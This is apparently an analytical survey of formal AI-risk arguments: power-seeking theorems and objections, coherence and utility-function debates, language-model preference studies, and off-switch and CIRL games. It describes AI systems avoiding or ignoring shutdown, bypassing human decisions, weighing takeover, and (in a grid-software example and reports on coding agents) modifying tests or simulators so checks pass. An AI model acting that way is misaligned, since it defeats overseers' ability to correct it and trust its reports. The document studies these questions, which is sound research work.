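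Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A robot that is off forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A robot that can choose between two rooms and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two. If it can choose among nine rooms, its power is 9/10.

Turner and colleagues then prove that a state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. They count one state as having more options than another only if, after relabeling some states, everything the agent could do from the second is also available from the first. It isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek power. In one of their examples, an agent can go north, to a state with a power of 3/4, or northeast, to a state with a power of 2/3. Going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3, because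 for most reward functions the more powerful state is a detour.

### What "most reward functions" means

A small example illustrates the shutdown results. Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off permanently or stay on and settle permanently into one of nine activities, which gives ten possible end states. Suppose also that their rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and that the discount factor γ is so close to 1 that rewards along the way don't affect which choice is optimal. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal with probability 9/10.

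Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on choosing a distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its numbers among the states. One action beats another for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function they start with, it is better in at least as many arrangements as the other is. With the numbers 1 to 10 on our ten end states, there are 3,628,800 arrangements. Being switched off gets the 10 in only 362,880 of them, so staying on is better in the other 90%.

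Every arrangement counts equally, however strange it would be to build a machine with that reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be likelier in practice than others. They also acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

One of their theorems, that keeping options open tends to be optimal, applies at any discount factor but requires symmetries that few environments have. Much weaker assumptions are enough if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. In that case, for most reward functions, an optimal policy will not settle in a given end state when it could reach several others. A robot that has been shut down can't move to any other state, so a policy that doesn't end in shutdown has to avoid it altogether.

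Pac-Man illustrates the theory. Moving left into a ghost ends the game, while other directions keep thousands of possible futures open, so most reward functions favour staying alive. Few of those reward functions resemble the game's real score. The theory also makes some reassuring predictions, such as that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to smash it straight away, since a broken vase leaves fewer options.

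Turner and colleagues present the further step from avoiding shutdown to taking over resources as a conjecture. They expect that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove superintelligent AI will seek power.

People still use the argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) has a section headed "Reward maximization leads to dangerous instrumental goals". The paper ties the danger to misspecification, arguing that instrumental goals would probably pose little risk if designers could specify the safety goal perfectly.

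### Counting shutdown ninety times

The result of the ten-state example changes if the modeller also records where the robot is when it goes off, even though the robot, the building and the off switch stay the same. Being off in the kitchen and being off in the hall become different end states, each with its own random reward. If the robot could be in any of ninety places when it goes off, there are 99 end states, and the robot stays on in nine of them. The probability that staying on is optimal falls from 9/10 to 9/99, or 1/11.

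Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this objection with an invented place called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around Dreamland as it likes but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems that predicted shutdown avoidance now predict that the agent will tend to enter it. With ninety states that the agent can choose among freely, Dreamland has a power of 90/91, compared with 1/2 for an ordinary shutdown.

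Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two poor choices. They can accept the prediction, in which case engineers could remove the threat by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with the second answer, but defenders who choose it give up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

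The disagreement is over which differences between states affect the agent's reward. The theorems take this as given, but the result depends on it. If all ninety off states share one random reward, staying on is again optimal with probability 9/10. If the nine on states also share a single random reward of their own, the probability is 1/2. Giving each state its own reward also makes counting in an MDP easy.

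### Other objections

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about a real agent by rearranging its rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values of the two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out as he did. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possibilities creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime. To say that an AI could easily have had different values, we need to know something about its training, and the model of Turner and colleagues doesn't include training.

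An agent can find power useful without being willing to seize it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Showing that agents would resist shutdown isn't enough, because that explains why people might fail to stop an agent that is already doing something terrible, but not why the agent would be doing it. Power, as the formula defines it, is equally useful to an agent with a benign goal, such as saving the whales.

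For evidence that AI need not be so single-minded, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said no, and gave sensible moral reasons. This evidence is old, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and Thorstad himself describes it as far from the best model. An answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence about what a system does when it is working on a task and a shortcut is available. Thorstad claims more broadly that language models understand enough about morality to be much less prone to exploit badly specified goals. But by 2026 there were reports of coding agents that modified the tests they were supposed to pass, and understanding what a person meant does not ensure that a system will do it.

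Gallow grants Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence's desires are like a random sample from all possible desires, and lets those desires concern anything about how the world goes, including what the agent itself does along the way. For example, an agent that wants to bring you milk as soon as possible gains nothing by stockpiling resources first, because that would delay the milk. In a one-off decision between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one.

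In a series of decisions, though, Gallow finds a bias towards options that allow more choices later. As in the ten-state example, this is because a single outcome is unlikely to be better than every one of many others. But this bias doesn't always favour survival. An agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the decision problem, and Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if it survives. Playing allows more later choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. It is also unclear whether removing humans would give an agent more choices, since other agents tend to force it to make decisions.

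Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask someone to name a number up to a billion, 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034, but it is still very unlikely.

Gallow agrees with Bostrom that agents will often tend to preserve their desires, because an agent that changes them will later make choices its present self would not want. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that anyone who claims power promotes most goals first needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

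*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea. It replaces the MDP with finite decision trees and allows any utility function over the final outcomes, so the agent no longer has to care about a discounted sum of rewards. Power is still useful for most goals, in several senses of power. But Tarsney also proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options. If one option gives a robot control of the kitchen and another gives it control of the attic, we may need to know what the robot wants to predict which it will choose. Its choice is easier to predict if one option gives it control of the whole house. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are also the agents people worry about most.

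### What the defenders can say

One complaint about the earlier results was that real agents are not optimal. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli showed that the results depend on the agent being retargetable, not on it being optimal. An agent is retargetable, roughly, if changing its reward function or some other setting can redirect it from one outcome to another. If a setting makes an agent choose shutdown, but rearranging that setting could have sent it to any of nine other outcomes, then most arrangements lead away from shutdown.

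The argument covers agents that settle for good enough, agents that choose partly at random, and even agents that minimize their expected utility. In our example, shutdown is the worst of the ten end states as rarely as it is the best, so a robot that always seeks the worst state also stays on nine times out of ten. Turner and Tadepalli also dropped the requirements that the agent see the full state of its world and have a finite number of options.

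This is much more general, but it doesn't deal with Dreamland. If rearranging the settings can direct an agent to any of ninety dream states, most arrangements will send it to one of them.

Krakovna and Kramar, two researchers at DeepMind, responded in 2023 to the worry that the theorems ignore training. They assume that the agent learns a goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can choose whether to shut down is likely to avoid shutting down. Training constrains how the agent's goal ranks familiar states but not unfamiliar ones, so the theorems' method of counting possible goals can still be applied to the unfamiliar states.

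This partly meets Thorstad's demand for a connection to training. It rules out goals that training would have corrected, but it doesn't show that a trained system's goals in unfamiliar states are effectively random. A person who has learned not to rob old ladies in one town generally doesn't rob them in the next, and Thorstad expects systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing to generalize similarly.

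Defenders can answer the Dreamland objection by saying that the environment and the agent's design determine the states, so a modeller cannot choose them freely. If a robot computes its reward from a camera image, and the image is blank whenever the robot is off, then it gets the same reward in all ninety places where it could be off. To get ninety different rewards, engineers would have to build a system that can tell the places apart and bases its reward on the differences. On this view, 9/10 and 1/11 are correct answers about two different robots.

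I find this a good answer for a robot whose reward function someone has written down.

It is harder to apply to a large trained network, where nobody has a list of the states or knows which differences matter to the system. Whether 9/10 or 1/11 is right then depends on how the network generalizes, which only experiments can settle.

### From a wrong reward to a catastrophe

Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that Bostrom and others thought power-seeking could make even a slightly wrong reward catastrophic, and that nobody had rigorously established this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a version of this claim is true. Its model omits most of the structure of an MDP. An agent that knows its environment chooses a policy and brings about an outcome, which might be a whole history of the world. The agent's objective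 is consequentialist, meaning it scores only the outcome and not the actions that led to it.

They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained network for a policy will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function will rearrange the world into something nobody wanted. Performance counts as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold *V*† set between these two levels. Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

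$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the information in bits. On the right, *p* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. The outcome used is the one with the highest average. The other factor measures how far the threshold lies above *V̄*, the average result the agent would achieve with an unrelated reward function, and *σ̄* is the standard deviation of that result. The designer needs to convey enough information to identify a safe outcome, and then enough to identify many more, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

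Suppose a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could patch this reward once they noticed the problem, but according to Marklund and colleagues, there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

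Whether the required information is prohibitive depends on the values assumed. If the threshold is 0.5, an unrelated reward function achieves about 0.01, and *p* is one in a million, the bound is roughly 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures by supposing that it could take terabytes to specify one outcome. But by their own analysis, the information needed to identify some safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough, so their conclusion holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

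The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the others. This assumption caused the trouble with Dreamland. Marklund and colleagues recognize the limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes come in groups that share a reward. They argue that the bound can remain very large because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work.

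They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, there is a proxy and a level of optimization at which the agent does better than an uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can convey. Optimizing the same proxy further can lead to disaster. Developers already limit optimization by stopping training early or keeping a language model close to its original behaviour, though this also limits how useful the system can be.

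The main theorem assumes that the agent carries out whichever policy maximizes the proxy. Turner has come to distrust that assumption. Turner remained proud of the original paper on power-seeking but called its focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. Turner thought the paper strongly encouraged the mistake of treating reward as the thing a trained system aims for, and later added disclaimers to it. Whether trained systems do aim for reward cannot be determined from these theorems. Turner thought the 2022 sequel made the same mistake to a lesser degree and had a real chance of applying to realistic agents, but hesitated to publicize even that paper for fear of reinforcing worries about "utility maximization" that seemed subtly misguided.

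## Must a capable agent maximize a utility function?

Researchers could defend Markov decision processes as a convenience, but many of them believed that any sufficiently capable agent would choose as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, because an agent that did otherwise would keep losing things it wanted. If they were right, expected utility theory predicted how advanced AI would behave and also happened to be tractable.

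Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2007. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, popularized it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The essay presents its examples as instances of "a large family of coherence theorems". The argument mattered for risk because it seemed to connect the formal results about maximizers to whatever machines people eventually built, regardless of the method.

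### The axioms and the money pump

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries match those of an expected-utility maximizer if and only if they satisfy four axioms. A lottery is a set of outcomes with probabilities attached, and a single guaranteed outcome counts as one.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
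- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will accept a small enough risk of Z to get X instead of Y. It will also turn down a gamble between X and Z in favour of Y if the chance of X is small enough.

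The theorem doesn't show why an agent should satisfy the axioms. People argue for that with money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leave it worse off by its own standards. In Yudkowsky's essay, the trades are taxi rides. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Francisco to San Jose, and San Jose to Berkeley will pay for a ride at every stop. After three rides at $10 each, they are back where they started and have spent $30.

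A violation of independence can also cost money. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $10 to a 90% chance of $12, but prefers a 45% chance of $12 to a 50% chance of $10. Many people have preferences like these because they value certainty. Now suppose the agent gets nothing if a coin lands tails, and either the certain $10 or the 90% chance of $12 if it lands heads, depending on the position of a switch. Before the toss, the agent pays a cent to move the switch from the $10 to the gamble. If the coin lands heads, it pays another cent to move the switch back.

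### The egg and the album

Completeness is harder to defend. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes an agent that can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. Adding a dollar to the egg tests whether the agent is indifferent. An indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, since even a tiny improvement breaks a tie. If the agent still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

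The agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either one. No utility function fits these preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both, and the egg with the dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone.

The agent starts with A+ and has no objection to swapping it for B, or to swapping B for A. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the egg but without the dollar. This looks like a money pump that only complete preferences can prevent.

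Thornley answers with a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A+, the rule forbids it to take A, so it keeps the album (B). This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A to B. Thornley shows that the rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

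The rule does require memory. An agent holding the album may accept the egg if it has never had the dollar, but not if it has given up the dollar. In an MDP, the state would therefore have to record rejected options as well as current possessions, which makes the agent more awkward to model but no less competent.

### What the theorems prove

Thornley also checked the results that people had cited as coherence theorems. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Leonard Savage are not about exploitation. The Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that another strategy beats, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for the three axioms other than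 completeness assume that completeness holds.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that theorems always have assumptions, and he proved a small theorem himself, showing that an agent that puts a price on every swap and cannot be money-pumped has no preference cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than having a utility function. Shah then agreed that there were no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition "pretty weird". In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales also criticized the argument that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation.

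### Any behaviour maximizes something

Shah had made a different criticism a few years earlier. Take any agent at all, and define a utility function over its history *h* and next action *a*:

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would do } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Whatever an agent does, it maximizes some utility function. A robot that twitches at random maximizes a function that rewards exactly those twitches, and a passenger who circles between three cities maximizes one that rewards circling. So if we know only that an agent maximizes some utility function, we can't conclude that it will pursue goals, resist shutdown or do anything else in particular.

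This is consistent with Thornley's example of an agent that no utility function fits, because the two arguments count different things as outcomes. Thornley's agent has no utility function over the egg, the dollar and the album. It does have one over whole histories, but so does everything else. To get a prediction from the theory, someone has to specify which differences between outcomes the agent may care about, and the axioms don't settle that.

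*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concluded that Shah was broadly correct but considered the issue more complex than he had made it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* called Shah's argument technically sound but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

### Pressure instead of proof

The best defence drops the claim that a capable agent must maximize a utility function. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments can be informative without ruling out any behaviour, as long as they make some behaviour more likely. Other defenders argue that almost any training environment that grades later results will penalize an agent for going in circles, so training should remove the strange preferences over histories that Shah's construction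 allows.

Shah's objection doesn't refute this version, because the training supplies the missing assumption that results matter. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that AI will be goal-directed, but says they don't come from coherence.

There is some evidence of such pressure. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), an economist's survey of tests for AI systems, cites a 2025 study in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded a language model for accurate forecasts. The model's probabilities became harder to exploit, even though nobody had trained it to be consistent. Tak and colleagues found in 2026 that language models often violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but did so much less when they reasoned for longer. However, Chadwick and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models still had inconsistencies that could be directly exploited.

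Thornley's rule limits this defence. Pressure to avoid losses gives an agent a reason to remove cycles in its preferences, but not to close a preferential gap, because the agent can avoid the loss without closing the gap. The pressure also doesn't determine what the agent wants. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

### Small worlds

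Savage's 1954 theorem derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, but Savage restricted the theory to "small worlds", in which a person can consider every relevant possibility, and every consequence of each act, before choosing. He thought that even planning a picnic was too complicated to do this way.

Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, concludes that using expected utility theory restricts AI to narrow applications, where worries about alignment may be less urgent. This is reassuring only about machines that depend on the theory. A language model can act without first listing everything that might happen. If Savage was right, the theory may be a poor guide to such a system, but that isn't evidence that the system is safe.

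### Values without a common scale, and norms tied to roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that expected utility has also narrowed researchers' idea of what AI should be aligned with. It describes a "preferentist" approach in which people roughly maximize a utility function, rational machines do the same, and an aligned machine satisfies one person's preferences or some combination of everyone's. Researchers who think this way tend to describe misalignment as a mismatch between the utility function a system learned and the one people intended, which makes matching the two functions the obvious remedy.

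This remedy is not available if people's values can't be ranked on one scale, as with privacy and a clean floor. A system that learns a single reward function from a resident's choices will still assign a rate of exchange between the two and apply it in situations the resident never considered. Any resulting failure will look like an inaccurate estimate of the resident's preferences, when the mistake was to assume that such a rate existed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to mathematical alternatives, such as utilities with several components or a range of values, which can leave some pairs of options unranked.

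Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to align AI with the norms of its social role instead of with preferences. An AI tax adviser that hides a client's income may satisfy the client's preferences perfectly, but it is a bad tax adviser. A utility function can penalize concealment, so the formalism can express this failure. But a researcher who asks only whether the system did what its user wanted will not notice it. One difficulty with the proposal is that somebody has to decide what each role requires. They say the people affected should negotiate the standards, and they present their paper as a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

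Roles also complicate tests of coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which models told to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made much less consistent choices. Andrews recommends testing a model within one role at a time, because it isn't clear that its answers in different roles should agree.

### Do language models have utility functions?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would prefer each option.

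They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome *i* over outcome *j* is then:

$$p_{ij}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the further apart two averages are, the more reliably the model should choose the outcome with the higher average. This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between each pair. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes.

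This is good evidence that cycles become rare as models grow, but weaker evidence of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how confidently a model chose, which they call a proxy. A forced choice between "A" and "B" leaves no way to express a preferential gap, and evenly split answers look like indifference. Adding a dollar to one option, as Thornley suggests, would help distinguish a gap from indifference.

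Stated preferences also predict behaviour only loosely. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. In an MDP, the standard formalism, each extra month of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Larger models' choices fit this pattern less well and fit a hyperbolic curve better. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can change its mind merely because time has passed. For example, if it divides a reward by one plus the number of months until it arrives, it prefers $150 in 14 months to $100 in 12. After 12 months, the $100 is available immediately, but the $150 is still two months away and worth only $50 to the agent, so it takes the $100.

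Preferences can be consistent whatever their content. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a ratio that presumably nobody intended. Larger models were more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is not what one would expect from a simple story about power-seeking. They were also more averse to future changes in their own values, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes. All these models are from early 2025 or before.

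### Systematic or erratic failures

An ideal expected utility maximizer may want the wrong thing, but it does not wander off halfway through a plan. Researchers who used it to picture advanced AI therefore had little reason to study erratic failures. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how common these are by giving models the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and dividing the error into two parts:

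$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and partly variance if its answers differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half still had a higher share, although the two halves were similarly accurate. This suggests that the pattern isn't due only to harder questions taking longer. A critic proposed another explanation, that long chains of reasoning can make more of the possible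 answers look plausible, whichever model produces them.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the study's measure of incoherence doesn't support this conclusion. A model that is almost always right can score very high on incoherence if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. A reply on behalf of the study conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing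 overstated the implications for alignment. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The study is also limited because nearly all its tasks had a known correct answer, and the researchers believed the models' training objectives suited those tasks. They expect bias to dominate when the training objective is badly chosen, because a more capable model will pursue the wrong objective more reliably. The study is therefore better evidence that long tasks produce erratic errors than that capable systems won't pursue bad goals.

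The results of Hägele and colleagues are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues combined repeated answers to short questions to find a model's typical preference, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model's answers varied. A model could rank outcomes consistently on average and still approach a long task differently each time.

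## What did game theory show about AI risk, and what did it leave out?

In a single-agent model, the person the machine is supposed to help is part of the environment. Researchers who wanted to model that person as a decision-maker turned to two-player games.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described a Markov game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with probabilities for the reward functions the human might have, and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act.

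Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. The robot knows only that the two values add up to 1, and at first it considers every split equally likely. If only the human's own items counted, the best choice would be two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot would learn from this only that the human prefers paperclips, so it would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead gives up 0.04 by making one of each, the robot infers that the human values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

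Older methods of inferring goals miss this, because they assume people act as if the robot weren't there. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes another problem with that assumption. If an action makes equal sense under two goals, a robot that sees it can't become certain which goal is right, however rational the human is.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. The robot moves first. It can take an action without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

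Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 6 if the human knows whether the action is good, because the human allows it when it is worth +10 and blocks it when it is worth −10.

The robot waits because the human knows something it doesn't, even though nobody has programmed it to value obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

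Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6\,(1-e)\times 10 \;-\; 0.4\,e\times 10 \;=\; 6-10e$$

This falls below 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4, and the robot acts alone. That threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that leans towards acting will wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure that it should act will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time, and a robot with no doubts won't wait for anyone who ever makes mistakes.

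The human in *The Off-Switch Game* is a little more realistic and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of the formula, the human gets about 48% of decisions wrong when the action is worth ±1, 27% at ±10 and under 1% at ±50. Even so, some people should not be given an off switch. The paper gives the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who shouldn't be able to switch the car off.

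If designers try to make a robot safe by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, it does less useful work. The researchers found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The result depends on treating the human as a player whose choice depends on what the action is worth, which makes the off switch useful to the robot. Suppose the human instead allows the action half the time, whatever it is worth. Waiting is then worth 1, so the robot should act. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) starts from a Markov decision process in which shutdown is a fixed risk of this kind. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 per step expects about 50 if it stays under human control. If it takes over, it expects 99, minus any losses from the takeover. The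 human's decision carries no information in this model, so the agent has nothing to learn by respecting it.

### What the robot has to get right

The argument assumes that there is one human, that everyone knows which player is in charge, and that the robot has a correct model of that human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when that model is wrong.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The human knows which value is right. One robot in ten contains a sign error, so it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. This robot is uncertain about what the human wants, as the theory recommends, but both values it considers favour the risky action. It takes that action whatever the human says, then ignores an order to shut down because it expects to gain by continuing. The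 result is a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than all the other cases together could add.

Programmers could force the robot to obey the shutdown order, which makes the average positive again. But if the faulty robot can get what it wants by a route where nobody can press the button, it will take it. If programmers instead offer a large reward for shutting down, robots without the fault will shut down too. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately, so that a mistake elsewhere would not disable it. Carey thought the framework could probably describe such a system.

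Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite Carey's result and compare a system that resists correction to an employee who avoids being fired through legal technicalities or manipulation. In the off-switch game, the robot can't manipulate the human, because the human's decision depends only on the value of the action and some random error.

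Another assumption is that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop it. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the old or the new type. Neither knows both. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

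| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best joint policy is for the assistant to run old code without asking and to ask only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human whose interests it shares. This is good for the human if the assistant has understood the situation correctly, but it removes the safeguard against the assistant being wrong. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

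Computational convenience did affect this line of research. Finding the best joint policy for two agents who see different things generally takes an enormous amount of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their game takes exponentially less because the human's reward function is the only private information in it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by another exponential factor by assuming that the human is fully informed. That assumption also hid a reason for the robot to avoid shutdown.

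The researchers acknowledged that they had left uncertainty about the robot's plans, a second human and errors in the model for future work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) soon extended the results to any pattern of human error. Russell, who helped invent the original game, also worked on the partially observable version.

### A race to build the first AI

Game theory can also describe the people who build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a competition between teams, each with a capability drawn at random from 0 to μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

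A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". At the maximum enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster in equilibrium depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0 |
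| Its own capability | 1/3 |
| Both capabilities | 5/12 |

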